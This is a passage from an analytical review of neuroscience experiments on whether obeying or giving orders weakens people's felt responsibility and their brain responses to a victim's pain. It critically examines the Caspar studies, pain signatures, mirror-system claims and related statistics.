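The researchers also calculated a score for guilt. Like the vicarious pain signature, the guilt signature is a pattern of weights, but its developers trained it to recognise scans of people who had just harmed someone else in an interaction. They derived it from 24 people in China, checked it on 19 in Switzerland and found that it did not respond to pain that people only saw or felt. When participants acted under orders, their guilt scores were lower and they rated themselves as less responsible. Because the guilt signature does not respond to the sight of pain alone, the lower guilt scores are unlikely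 to reflect only the weaker vicarious pain response.

The researchers conclude only that the weaker response "could be linked to" lower responsibility and guilt. According to PsyPost, they argue partly by analogy with earlier research in which parts of the anterior cingulate and insula responded more strongly when a person was solely to blame for someone's pain. Cui and colleagues reported that pattern, but the victim's innocence may have caused it, so the analogy adds less support than it seems to.

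Orders do not remove guilt altogether. Cheng, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, analysed data from 56 people who followed written orders to start short animations of a person either hurting someone or doing something harmless. Participants afterwards rated their guilt at 4.1 for the harmful actions and 1.0 for the harmless ones, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 7 (very guilty). They also took slightly longer to start the harmful animations, averaging 1.23 seconds compared with 1.14.

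Participants in that study had also completed a questionnaire on psychopathic traits, such as fearlessness and coldness. These traits affected how closely guilt was tied to doing harm, both in the ratings and in the anterior midcingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to guilt. Those who obeyed harmful orders quickly tended to report more guilt, mainly if they scored low on fearlessness, so quick obedience is not a reliable sign of indifference. The experiment shows that people differ in how guilty they feel under orders, though nobody was really hurt. Because everyone in the scanner was under orders, it does not show whether the orders made any of them feel less guilty than a free choice would have.

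### Orders and the sense of agency

Caspar and colleagues found in 2016 that temporal binding was about as weak under orders as when the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down, so people who say they felt less responsible under orders may not just be making excuses. In the first experiment, everyone made free choices before taking orders, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the difference between the two. The second experiment, with 20 women, counterbalanced the combinations of conditions and found a similar difference. On average, participants estimated the interval between action and outcome at 366 milliseconds for free choices and about 425 under orders.

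Participants rated their responsibility at 18 out of 100 when the experimenter moved their finger, about half their rating for obeying an order. The difference seems reasonable, since a person can refuse an order.

Orders affected binding even without harm, lengthening the estimates on harmless trials as well as harmful ones. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between a group that gave shocks and a group that only took five pence from the other person each time. People who give up responsibility to avoid guilt ought to do so mainly when they have something to feel guilty about, so these results fit Milgram's account better than Bandura's. Caspar and colleagues state in their 2021 paper that they are not claiming that coercion leads people to strategically displace responsibility for harmful outcomes.

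Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found a reduced sense of agency in commanders as well as in the people who obeyed them. Taking orders therefore cannot be the only thing that weakens agency, and the agency lost by the person obeying does not simply pass to the commander. This makes the agency experiments less useful for predicting how commanders respond.

Results from scanners are less consistent. In the 2021 study, 25 participants estimated delays of less than a second in the scanner. Such short delays were possible because the researchers analysed brain activity before the outcome and did not need to isolate the response to the pain. Orders reduced the average responsibility rating from 855 to 316, in arbitrary units, but hardly changed binding. Participants underestimated the interval by 73 milliseconds when they chose freely and by 74 under orders. A second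 group of 25, tested outside the scanner, had 16 milliseconds less binding under orders. That difference was significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.036), but a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that the orders had less force in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room, as in Milgram's telephone version. If so, it is odd that responsibility ratings still fell by more than half. People may instead feel less responsible for an act while still feeling that they performed it. This would be consistent with the responsibility view, which concerns blame, but temporal binding would then be a poor measure of felt responsibility.

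Participants also differed widely from one another. Under orders, activity in the medial frontal gyrus, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was higher in participants whose binding persisted and in those who continued to feel responsible. The researchers suggest that this activity reflects an effort to act autonomously, which may help preserve a sense of accountability. It might instead result from feeling accountable for something one would rather not do. The activity came before the outcome, so it does not show that people who kept their sense of responsibility responded more strongly to the victim's pain.

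A 2025 study of officer cadets did find weaker binding under orders in the scanner. Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues scanned 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), an announcement from the study's funder, the BIAL Foundation. They found no significant differences between the two groups, which Cleeremans took to mean that everyday environments have minimal influence on the neural basis of moral decisions. With groups this small, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Cadets are also unusual among soldiers because they are trained to take responsibility. Cleeremans mentions an earlier study that linked low military rank to a weaker sense of agency.

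In an experiment on disobedience from the same project, participants were ordered to give a shock and chose whether to comply. Military participants had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed, according to the researchers' summary, BIAL Foundation's *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*. But if obedience weakens agency because the person is no longer acting on her own decision, refusing an order should strengthen it. Perhaps soldiers feel more in control when they do what their role requires, which would be a different explanation for changes in agency from the one the responsibility view relies on.

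### What else an order changes

An order removes a decision, which changes how often shocks occur as well as how responsible participants feel. In the 2020 study, participants gave shocks on about 38 per cent of free trials and 50 per cent of ordered ones. Rare events tend to evoke larger brain responses than common ones, so the freely chosen shocks may have evoked more activity partly because they were rarer. Cui's comparison between mistakes made by one person and mistakes made by two does not have this problem, because the two kinds of trial were almost equally common.

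Free choice also lets participants select the trials on which they give a shock. If they give shocks when they happen to feel least for the victim, their average response should be weaker for freely chosen shocks than for ordered ones. The researchers found the opposite, so this selection cannot explain the result and may hide part of it. But people may also take more interest in money they chose to earn than in money they earned by following an order. This could explain the weaker response in the dorsal striatum under orders, but it would not readily explain why participants rated the ordered shocks as less painful.

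Attention is a more serious problem. In the 2016 experiments, the experimenter stood beside the participant and watched her while giving orders, but looked elsewhere when she was free to choose. In the second experiment, Caspar and colleagues also measured the N1, an early trough in the EEG, in response to the identical tone that followed each key press. It averaged 10.7 microvolts deep after free choices and 8.2 after orders, and the researchers found no evidence that this reduction depended on whether a shock came with the tone. Orders therefore weakened the response to a meaningless tone, which gave participants no reason to feel guilty. If orders weaken the response to everything that follows an action, they might weaken the response to pain without changing how responsible participants feel.

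If orders reduce brain activity in general, subtracting the trials without a shock removes a reduction that is equally large with and without a shock, but not a proportional one. For example, a region's activity might be 10 with a shock and 6 without when the participant chooses freely, a contrast of 4. If orders reduce all activity by a fifth, the figures become 8 and 4.8, and the contrast falls to 3.2. The vicarious pain response would appear to have weakened by a fifth, even though orders had no specific effect on it.

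Pressure from the authority could also reduce the response. According to a commentary in The Psychologist, a person who refuses an order may risk injury or her career, so she could benefit from being able to reduce her empathy in such situations. On this account, she responds less because she is protecting herself, whether or not she thinks someone else is to blame. A commander who can decide freely does not face this pressure, so the account gives no reason to expect a weaker response from her.

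These alternatives are hard to rule out because most of the evidence connecting responsibility with the brain response is correlational. Orders reduce both felt responsibility and the response to pain, but they may reduce each separately. The argument would be stronger if the people whose felt responsibility fell the most also had the largest fall in their response to pain. In the 2021 study, participants with a larger fall in responsibility ratings tended to have a larger fall in binding, but neither is a measure of the response to pain, and the correlation was only 0.38, so either one accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the other. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* notes that similar factors influence agency and the brain's processing of outcomes, but that researchers have rarely found a reliable correlation between the two.

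Comparing human and machine executors avoids several of these problems. The commander decides freely in both cases, so the main difference is how much of the blame the executor can take. However, a person may also attract more attention than a device.

A comparison by Caspar and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that felt responsibility alone sets the response. Commanders in the 2022 study had weaker responses in SII and the inferior parietal lobule than people in the 2020 study who acted directly under orders, even though the commanders had decided freely and the direct actors had a superior to blame.

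## The view that the brain measures show less than is claimed

Sceptics doubt that a weaker brain response to a victim's pain means weaker feeling for the victim. The distance view and the responsibility view both assume that it does, and disagree only about why a commander would feel less. If SII responds less in a commander than in a direct actor, the commander may feel less for the victim, but she may also have been looking elsewhere, or the activity may have had little to do with feeling.

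### Felt pain and seen pain

The claim that people share the pain they see rests largely on the overlap in anterior insula and cingulate activity between feeling pain and seeing it. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan et al., 2016) gives several reasons to think this overlap is weak evidence. It cites a meta-analysis of more than 3,500 neuroimaging studies in which these two regions were among the most frequently active, whatever the task. Only a small minority of neurons in the cingulate respond to pain, and others respond to attention, movement and expected reward. Parts of the cingulate thought to encode pain can also become active in people born unable to feel it.

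One explanation is that both regions respond to salience, meaning whatever seems important at the moment. A painful shock is usually the most important event in a trial, so salience alone could produce a larger response to a shock than to no shock. Lieberman and Eisenberger used the same database of studies to argue that cingulate activity is statistically associated with pain. Krishnan and colleagues accept that parts of the region may favour pain on average, but this does not solve the problem of reverse inference.

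They therefore compared patterns across the whole brain. In one part of the experiment, 28 participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the left forearm or foot. In another, they looked at pictures of injuries to other people's hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. They rated the intensity after every trial, and their average ratings for heat and pictures were about the same.

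For felt pain, the researchers used an existing pattern, the Neurologic Pain Signature. Its score was higher for the strongest heat than for the weakest in every participant, but it did not rise as the pictures became more painful. For seen pain, they trained a new pattern, testing it on each participant after training it on the others. It separated the most painful pictures from the least painful in 89 per cent of participants for pictures of hands and in all participants for pictures of feet, but it did not separate strong heat from weak. The weights of the two patterns were almost uncorrelated across about 104,000 voxels (*r* = −0.03).

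The patterns also drew on different parts of the brain. The anterior insula, the cingulate and SII contributed to the pattern for felt pain. The pattern for seen pain relied on the amygdala and on regions involved in thinking about what others think and want, including the temporoparietal junction. If Krishnan and colleagues are right, the weaker SII response that Caspar and colleagues found in commanders could leave their understanding of the victim's pain largely intact.

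By contrast, Zhou and colleagues, who trained the signature used in the 2022 commander study, found that their patterns for seen pain also predicted how much pain people in a separate dataset felt from heat on their own skin.

| | Krishnan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training sample | 28 | 238 |
| Instruction | Imagine the injury happening to you | Watch attentively |
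| What the pattern learned to do | Predict how painful each picture seemed | Separate painful pictures from harmless ones |
| Response to heat on a person's own skin | No reliable response | Predicted the pain |

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement, because imagining oneself in another person's place takes effort that might have recruited the regions for thinking about other minds. The small sample may also matter. When Krishnan and colleagues retrained their pattern without the visual cortex, it picked out the stronger heat in 18 of 28 participants (64 per cent). That is not significantly better than guessing, but with so few people a weak relation between seen and felt pain could easily go undetected.

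The signatures could still be useful for comparing roles despite these two results. A commander may register the victim's pain without sharing it, and a signature of seen pain could still show whether she registers it less than a direct actor does. For this purpose, the signature mainly has to respond to pain rather than to anything upsetting. Zhou's signature hardly separated upsetting pictures without pain from neutral ones. This was not simply because the upsetting pictures were too mild, since independent raters scored them 3.1 points higher for arousal than the neutral pictures on a nine-point scale, the same gap as between pictures of injured limbs and their harmless counterparts.

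A pattern of activity across the whole brain may also be more specific than a pattern within one region. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which felt and seen pain shared a pattern in the left anterior insula, but disgust and unfairness produced it too.

How well the signature transfers to a new kind of scene is less certain. Zhou and colleagues trained separate patterns on injured limbs and on faces in pain. When used to tell a painful picture from a neutral one, the limb pattern was correct 69 per cent of the time for faces and 96 per cent for limbs. The face pattern was correct 78 per cent of the time for limbs. So each pattern captured something general about pain and something particular to the pictures it was trained on. The commander study used a different kind of scene, in which the victim's hand twitches but no knife, wound or grimace appears on the screen.

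Even a specific pattern, one that responds to injuries but not to other upsetting sights, will respond less if the person barely looks at the injury. Unlike a direct actor, a commander has just watched an executor's button go down. The arrow that reminded participants to look at the victim's hand would have reduced this problem, but some of the commander's attention may have stayed on the executor.

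### Whether mirror activity means empathy

Krishnan and colleagues quote Marco Iacoboni, who described empathy as "built bottom up from relatively simple mechanisms of action production and perception". On this account, when a woman sees another person's hand jerk, her mirror system helps her understand and share what that person is going through.

Gregory Hickok, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur, prominent critics of this idea, argue that mirror activity need not produce understanding or empathy. Finding that a region is active during both action and observation does not show what the activity contributes. The woman might use other parts of her brain to recognise the twitch as a sign of pain, and her motor regions might respond only afterwards. Or, because she has watched her own fingers press buttons thousands of times, the sight of a finger on a button could activate the regions that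 move her own out of habit, without adding to what she understands about the victim. In either case, a commander whose mirror system responds less than a direct actor's could feel just as much for the victim.

If mirror activity indicated empathy, callous people should show less mirror activity. *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain* (Camara, Halder and colleagues, 2026) cites research on criminal offenders and on people in the general population that found the reverse. Participants with callous traits had more mu suppression when they saw pain, although another study did not find this. The researchers who observed the effect attributed it to attention or closer monitoring of the painful event. The finding could mean that mu suppression is a poor measure of mirror activity, or that mirror activity is a poor guide to empathy.

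Defenders of the mirror system can reply that interfering with it changes how people perceive pain. De Lillo, Korpal and colleagues (2026), in *A causal and dissociable role for the right inferior frontal gyrus*, cite an experiment in which disrupting this mirror-system region with magnetic pulses made people slower to perceive pain in others. In their own experiment, they tried to make the region more excitable by passing a weak current through the scalp for twenty minutes. Half of the 52 participants received the current over the right inferior frontal gyrus and half over the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in thinking about other minds. Everyone also had a sham session, in which the current stopped after forty seconds, and participants could not tell which session was real.

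In both sessions, participants rated how much pain the people in a series of pictures were in, from 0 to 100. Stimulating the prefrontal region had no effect, but stimulating the right inferior frontal gyrus changed the average ratings.

| Picture | Sham | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical pain | 60.1 | 63.6 |
| Similar scene without physical pain | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Social pain, such as rejection | 55.8 | 50.3 |
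| Similar scene without social pain | 11.1 | 10.5 |

Stimulation raised ratings for physical scenes and lowered them for social pain, so it did not raise ratings across the board. But De Lillo and colleagues found no evidence that the rise was larger for painful physical scenes than for harmless ones. Some of the harmless pictures showed near misses with sharp objects, and the researchers suggest that stimulation made participants more alert to possible harm.

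The researchers changed the region's activity and the ratings changed, which is evidence that the region affects how people judge bodily harm. It is weaker evidence that the region produces empathy. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference between the two groups, and De Lillo and colleagues say that the more complex interactions, on which their main conclusion depends, need replication.

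### What the late brain waves reveal about a person

Camara and colleagues tested whether the EEG response to seeing others in pain reflects empathy. They showed 37 healthy adults pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations, each for half a second. The late positive potential was larger for the painful pictures, as in earlier research. If this difference measured empathy, it should have been greater in people who described themselves as more empathic or who thought the pictures showed more pain. Camara and colleagues found neither relation.

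Camara and colleagues list several earlier studies that found a correlation between EEG responses and self-reported empathy, several that did not, and a recent systematic review that found no significant association between empathy scores and these waves. But people answer empathy questionnaires by reporting how they usually react, and they may be poor judges of this. A generally empathic person might also respond weakly to a photograph of a stranger's foot. The absence of a correlation is therefore stronger evidence against using the waves to rank people by empathy than against using them to compare the same person in two roles.

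The late positive potential tended to differ less between painful and harmless pictures in participants who scored higher on callousness (*r* = −0.34) or uncaring behaviour (*r* = −0.36). This suggests that the response is related to concern for others, though perhaps only because callous people find such pictures less worthy of attention. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for callousness runs from −0.60 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be substantial or almost zero.

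The researchers then tested whether a computer could tell from a single trial if the person had seen a painful or a harmless picture. They tried five classification algorithms on each participant's recordings, with about 160 trials per person. To count as better than guessing, an algorithm had to be right on at least 56.25 per cent of trials, or 90 of 160. The best algorithm's median accuracy was 56.1 per cent, just below the threshold, and its accuracy for individual participants ranged from 40 to 70 per cent.

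A response can be real on average and still be almost invisible on a single trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that painful pictures raise the voltage by 1 microvolt, while unrelated activity varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10. The best possible guess from one trial would be right only about 52 per cent of the time. Averaging 80 trials of each kind reduces the uncertainty about one person's difference to about 1.6 microvolts, since

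√(10²/80 + 10²/80) ≈ 1.6

and averaging over 37 similar people reduces it to about 0.26. The difference of 1 microvolt would then be nearly four times the uncertainty.

The experiments on commanders and intermediaries compare averages over many trials, so Camara's result does not undermine them. But on this evidence, nobody could tell from a commander's EEG after a single shock how much she felt for the victim. Camara's participants saw still pictures of strangers they had not hurt, so a live victim might produce a clearer signal. Camara and colleagues mention one study in which inducing guilt improved classification, but it did not include a formal test of whether accuracy exceeded chance.

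### Whether the responses affect what people do

Even if the response to seen pain consists partly of attention, it could still influence behaviour. If people with a weaker response are more willing to hurt others, or less willing to help them, then a fall in a commander's response matters whether or not it counts as empathy. Evidence for this link comes from a few experiments in which researchers altered brain activity and behaviour changed, and from a larger number in which they measured both and found a correlation.

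Experiments that altered brain activity, such as silencing the cingulate in rats, are more convincing. Selene Gallo and colleagues reported in 2018 that altering activity in the human primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and bodily sensation, changed how much people helped. This finding is difficult to explain if somatosensory activity is only a by-product of seeing pain. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues cited the result in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (2023) and adapted the same task for the scanner.

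*When the brain says “No!”* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024) describes a virtual version of Milgram's procedure in which researchers used a weak current to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction. Participants were then quicker to harm an avatar when told to. The avatar could not feel anything, and faster obedience does not show that people would obey more often. The region is also part of Krishnan's pattern for seen pain but not the one for felt pain, so taking the victim's point of view may restrain people even if they do not share the victim's sensations.

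None of these experiments tested commanders. Gallo's participants could reduce a stranger's pain at their own expense, and someone who has ordered that pain for a reward may react differently to it. The experiments make it plausible that a weaker response would lead commanders to do more harm, but they do not show how much more.

Ioumpa and colleagues measured helping without altering the brain. Participants watched a video of a woman in pain, which they believed was live, and received six credits. Each credit they gave up reduced the strength of her next painful stimulus by one point on a ten-point scale, and they could keep the rest as money. The researchers analysed the scans of 29 people.

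When participants saw the woman's face, they gave more on trials where the insula, the cingulate and SII were more active. Scores on Krishnan's vicarious pain signature also rose with donations, with a Bayes factor of 242. When participants saw only her hand, the Bayes factor was 1.5, which is weak evidence either way. Scores on the signature for felt pain also rose with donations in both conditions, though the Bayes factor for hands was only 2.2. This fits poorly with Krishnan's finding that the felt pain signature does not track seen pain, and gives some support to the idea that people share the pain they see.

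Donations closely followed the amount of pain in the video, with an average correlation of 0.82 for faces. A more painful video could therefore have increased both the brain response and the donation without the response causing the donation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether, among equally painful videos, people gave more when their brains responded more.

Ioumpa and colleagues also compared mirror-pain synesthetes, who say they feel others' pain in their own bodies, with people who reported no such experiences. The synesthetes gave an average of 3.3 credits per trial, and the others gave 1.9. The synesthetes' donations were also more closely tied to activity in and around SII when they saw the hand. This fits the idea that shared sensation motivates helping. However, the researchers assigned people to the two groups by asking about these experiences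 at the end of the session, and someone who had just given away a lot of money to spare a stranger pain may have been more likely to say yes.

### People who refused to give shocks

Refusing an order to hurt someone is closer to the situations that arise in chains of command. Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar adapted the usual shock procedure so that participants could disobey. The experimenter ordered a shock on 80 of 120 trials and no shock on the other 40, and participants earned five cents for each shock they gave. Nobody refused in pilot sessions, so the researchers began telling participants that they did not have to follow the instructions. After that, almost everyone refused at least once. Fourteen of the 56 people analysed refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to shock.

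The victim was a confederate, and the experimenters had secretly lowered the current until it made her hand twitch without hurting her. Participants still rated the pain from shocks they gave under orders at 587 out of 1,000, compared with 114 when there was no shock. Their brain responses therefore reflected the pain they believed they were seeing.

The researchers compared participants' brain responses when they obeyed an order to give a shock with their responses when they obeyed an order not to. People with a larger difference in the left temporoparietal junction (*r* = 0.40) and the precuneus (*r* = 0.39), another region involved in thinking about other minds, refused more often. The correlation for the anterior insula was 0.34 on both sides of the brain, which was not significant after correction for the number of regions tested. If the response to a victim's pain helps people refuse,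 this result suggests that taking the victim's perspective matters at least as much as sharing the pain.

But refusing may itself have strengthened the response. Someone who refuses a tenth of the orders to shock, and obeys every order not to, gives 72 shocks in 120 trials, while someone who refuses four-fifths of them gives only 16. The rarity of shocks alone could produce a larger response in the second person, even if the response had no influence on the decision to refuse.

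Tricoche and colleagues also tested for influence more directly, by checking whether a participant's response to one shock predicted what she did on the next trial, and found no significant relation. People who refused more often did not rate the shocks as more painful, but they more often said that they had refused for moral reasons (*r* = 0.47 in one of the two scanning sessions). A person who thinks it wrong to hurt a stranger for money can refuse for that reason, however strongly she responds to the twitching hand.

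Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) later compared the same civilians with 53 Belgian officer cadets in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*. The cadets refused less often, and only six refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to shock. Military training may explain this, but the reward also differed. Cadets are not allowed to earn extra money during working hours, so their earnings went to an organisation of their choice. A cadet who gave a shock was raising money for a cause, which is easier to justify than keeping the five cents.

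Cadets who refused more often also reported feeling worse about giving shocks and more sorry for the victim, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.65. These correlations were not significant among civilians. In the scanner, refusal was associated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction and the anterior insula in cadets, and in the left temporoparietal junction and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in civilians. The researchers infer that cadets relied more on sharing the victim's feelings and civilians more on understanding them. The cadets' reports lend this some support, but Krishnan and colleagues warn against this kind of inference from scans.

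### What the three views predict

The sceptical view implies that the response will depend on where people look, how often shocks occur and what else is on the screen, so it predicts no fixed order of roles. It also implies that the response can differ between two roles without a difference in feeling. The distance and responsibility views make more definite predictions, which differ most clearly for machines and intermediaries. The table assumes that the direct actor and the commanders choose freely, that shocks are equally common in every role and that everyone sees the same video of the victim.

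| Role | Distance view | Responsibility view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct actor | Strongest response | Strongest response | Strong, because there is no executor to watch |
| Commander of a human | Weaker | Weaker, if she can shift blame onto the executor | Weaker, if the executor draws her attention |
| Commander of a machine | About as weak as with a human | Close to a direct actor's | Weaker, if the device draws her attention |
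| Intermediary | About as weak as a commander's | Weakest, because she can also blame whoever gave the order | Like a commander's, unless taking orders makes her less attentive to the outcome |

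## Giving the order compared with pressing the button

The distance and responsibility views differ on whether an intermediary should respond less than a commander. In a 2022 scanner experiment, Caspar and colleagues compared commanders with intermediaries, then compared both groups with the direct actors they had scanned for their 2020 study.

### The people in the scanner

Of the 40 participants, the researchers analysed the scans of 23, including 17 women. They left out the 12 people who had given too few shocks, two who had done the opposite of what the experimenter told them, one who had kept giving shocks when ordered not to, one who had moved too much, and one for whom the scanner had failed.

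Excluding the 12 reluctant participants changed the sample considerably. With them included, commanders ordered an average of about 24 shocks in 60 trials. The 12 ordered at most four each, so the others must have averaged at least 33. The brain results therefore come from people who, when free to choose, hurt a stranger for five cents on about half the trials or more. Across this experiment and the EEG experiment that followed it, people who ordered more shocks tended to score higher on a psychopathy scale that measures callousness (*r* = 0.37). If giving an order mainly affects people who would otherwise feel a lot for the victim, this sample was poorly suited to detecting the effect.

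### Commanders and intermediaries

Each participant completed sixty trials in each of three conditions: commanding a human, commanding a machine, and acting as an intermediary with a human executor. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

| | Commander of a human | Commander of a machine | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of shocks in 60 trials | 24.3 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
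| Felt responsibility | 81% | 82% | 56% |

The experimenter ordered 30 shocks from each intermediary, but ten participants refused some orders, which brought the average down to almost exactly the number that commanders chose. Shocks were therefore about equally common in all three conditions, which removes one possible cause of differences in the brain response.

Participants felt much less responsible as intermediaries than when commanding a human (Bayes factor about 1,900). The evidence for a difference in felt responsibility between commanding a human and commanding a machine was inconclusive (Bayes factor 0.47).

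With the three conditions combined, the anterior cingulate, the insula and SII were more active when participants saw a shock than when they saw none, so the procedure produced a vicarious pain response. But Caspar and colleagues found no region where this response differed reliably between any two conditions, even though felt responsibility was 25 points lower in one condition than in another.

This result supports the distance view only slightly, because the experiment could have missed quite a large difference. The researchers calculate that it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.9, where *d* is the average difference between two conditions divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. At 0.9, about four people in five would respond more weakly in one condition than in the other. At *d* = 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium effect,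 about seven in ten would. An experiment with 23 people and the same strict threshold would detect a difference of that size only about one time in six.

The vicarious pain signature is more sensitive than a voxel-by-voxel comparison because it gives one score per person and needs no correction for thousands of tests. It also showed no clear difference between the roles. The Bayes factor for intermediaries against commanders of a human was 0.28, so the data were between three and four times more likely if the two roles were alike. For intermediaries against commanders of a machine it was 0.45, which is inconclusive. The average scores followed the order that the responsibility view predicts, with commanders of a machine highest and intermediaries lowest, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

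The experimenter's position should have made a difference between commanders and intermediaries easier to find. Participants believed she was speaking from inside the scanner room when they were intermediaries and from outside it when they were commanders. In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed more when the experimenter was close. If closeness also makes it easier to leave responsibility to the experimenter, intermediaries had another reason to respond less.

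Participants' own ratings of the pain might have helped, but the rating scale appeared at random and often never appeared on one kind of trial. Only nine people rated trials both with and without a shock in every condition, so the researchers did not analyse the ratings.

### Commanders and direct actors

The direct actors in the 2020 study delivered some shocks by choice and others under orders. The researchers compared each of these two conditions with each of the three new ones, first voxel by voxel and then with the signature. In the table, a positive *d* means the direct actors had the higher signature score.

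| Direct actors (2020) | Compared with (2022) | Regions with a weaker response in the 2022 group | Signature: *d* | *p* | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Intermediary | SII, inferior frontal gyrus, inferior parietal lobule | 0.69 | 0.015 | 3.44 |
| Free | Commander of a human | Inferior parietal lobule, fusiform gyrus | 0.42 | 0.128 | 0.73 |
| Free | Commander of a machine | None found | 0.33 | 0.237 | 0.50 |
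| Under orders | Intermediary | None found | 0.44 | 0.114 | 0.80 |
| Under orders | Commander of a human | Accounts differ | 0.16 | 0.560 | 0.32 |
| Under orders | Commander of a machine | None found | 0.03 | 0.914 | 0.28 |

(The published value of *d* in the bottom row is 0.30, but the test statistic beside it, *t* = 0.108, implies 0.03.)

Only free direct actors and intermediaries differed clearly on the signature, and even that result is fragile. Its *p* value of 0.015 is weaker evidence because it is the smallest of six comparisons. Multiplying it by six, the simplest correction, gives 0.09. The two groups also differ in two ways, because an intermediary neither decides on the shock nor delivers it. Orders had already weakened direct actors' response in a 2020 study, so part of the intermediaries' weaker response may come from not making the decision.

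Isolating the effect of delegation requires comparing people who decide freely in both roles. Comparing free direct actors with commanders of a human on the signature gives a Bayes factor of 0.73 for a difference. A reader who initially put the probability of a difference at 50 per cent would now put it at 42 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* is also very wide, from about −0.1 to 1.0, so commanders might respond far less than direct actors or slightly more.

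Caspar and colleagues describe every comparison except the clear one as evidence, or close to evidence, that there is no effect. By their own criterion, this requires a Bayes factor below one third, and only the two comparisons between commanders and direct actors under orders meet it. The signature results for the other comparisons they describe this way are inconclusive.

The researchers give two different accounts of how voxel-by-voxel activity differed between people who commanded a human and people who acted directly under orders. When discussing the scanner experiment, they report that the direct actors had more activity in the posterior medial frontal gyrus, which they link to conflict and uncertainty about decisions. In the general discussion, they name SII and the inferior parietal lobule instead. Both accounts could be correct if several regions differed and the researchers listed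 only some of them each time. But the accounts support different conclusions, because more medial frontal activity could mean that people who obey an order feel more conflict about it than the person who gives it, while more SII activity could mean that they respond more to the victim's pain.

The disagreement matters because the commanders' weaker response in SII and the inferior parietal lobule seemed to count against the responsibility view. Caspar and colleagues conclude that performing the act affects the empathic response more than having the power to decide, and add that the signature results support this. For these two roles the signature results do not support it, because the Bayes factor of 0.32 slightly favours no difference. The case against the responsibility view therefore depends on which account of the regions is right.

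### Two samples of people

The claim that commanding weakens the response to pain rests entirely on comparisons between the 2020 and 2022 samples. Caspar and colleagues describe activity in the 23 people scanned in 2022 as "equally low" when they were commanders and when they were intermediaries. This could be because delegating the press weakens the response, or because these people happened to respond weakly to other people's pain whatever their role.

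The same ambiguity remains when both roles are free or both are under orders. Free direct actors scored 0.42 higher on the signature than free commanders of a human, and direct actors under orders scored 0.44 higher than intermediaries. The gap is nearly the same in both comparisons, and it could come from not pressing the final button or from a difference between the two groups of people.

The number of significant brain maps does not resolve this, because the six comparisons are not independent. The same participants appear in several of them, so an unusual sample on either side could affect them all. If the comparisons were independent, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 per cent, and the chance of three would be much lower.

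The two samples went through the same sequence of events in each trial and were about the same age. The 2020 participants averaged 25, according to PsyPost, and the 23 people in the 2022 analysis averaged 24. Direct actors and commanders did not differ significantly in how many shocks they gave, but the estimated differences were about half a standard deviation, and the Bayes factors were inconclusive (0.85 for commanders of a human and 1.18 for commanders of a machine). The groups could therefore have differed in how willing they were to hurt someone and in how rare the shocks were.

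The wait before the shock may also have differed. Caspar and colleagues state in their procedure that the shock came 2.5 to 6 seconds after the key press, as in the earlier study, but in their general discussion they state that it came 3 to 9 seconds after the executor's press. If the longer figure is right, commanders waited longer than direct actors to see the result, and the researchers suggest that long delays might weaken empathy.

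Scanning the same people as both direct actors and commanders would remove most of these doubts. A generally unresponsive person would score low in both roles, so subtracting one score from the other would cancel out her low baseline.

### What the executor adds to the scene

Even if the samples were perfectly matched, only the commanders would have seen an executor press a button shortly before the victim's hand twitched.

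Pressing the button could reduce activity in the executor's mirror-system regions without reducing feeling for the victim. Brain regions often respond less to something when they have just responded to something similar, so a region that has just responded to the executor's finger movement may respond less to the twitch of the victim's hand. Subtracting the trials without a shock would not remove this effect. The executor presses a button in those trials too, so the subtraction removes only the response to the press itself.

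The final press could also matter because a direct actor learns over dozens of trials that moving her own finger makes another person's hand jerk. Seeing the jerk might come to reactivate the movement that caused it, which is the kind of learned association that critics of the mirror system emphasise. A commander also presses a button, but someone else's movement comes between her press and the jerk, so she would have less opportunity to form the association, however much she felt for the victim.

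The regions that differed make these explanations plausible. The inferior parietal lobule is part of the mirror system, and Caspar and colleagues suggest that it may have processed the hand movement that signalled the shock. The fusiform gyrus helps people recognise faces and bodies, so a weaker response there might mean that commanders looked less closely at the hand. The researchers named only these two regions when they compared free direct actors with free commanders of a human. They did not name the anterior insula or the anterior cingulate in any comparison between the two samples.

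In the 2020 study, by contrast, following orders weakened responses in the cingulate and in an area that included the insula among people who pressed the button themselves. Taking away a person's decision may therefore affect how she feels the victim's pain, while taking away the button press affects how she processes the action. However, with a few dozen people and a strict statistical threshold, the comparison between giving the order and pressing the button could have missed a difference in the insula.

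SII offers the best case for a stronger conclusion, because it processes touch and also responds when people see others being touched. It responded less in intermediaries than in people who freely decided and pressed the button themselves. But intermediaries neither made the decision nor made the final press, so this difference does not show that delegating the press alone weakens the response.

### How the press release put it

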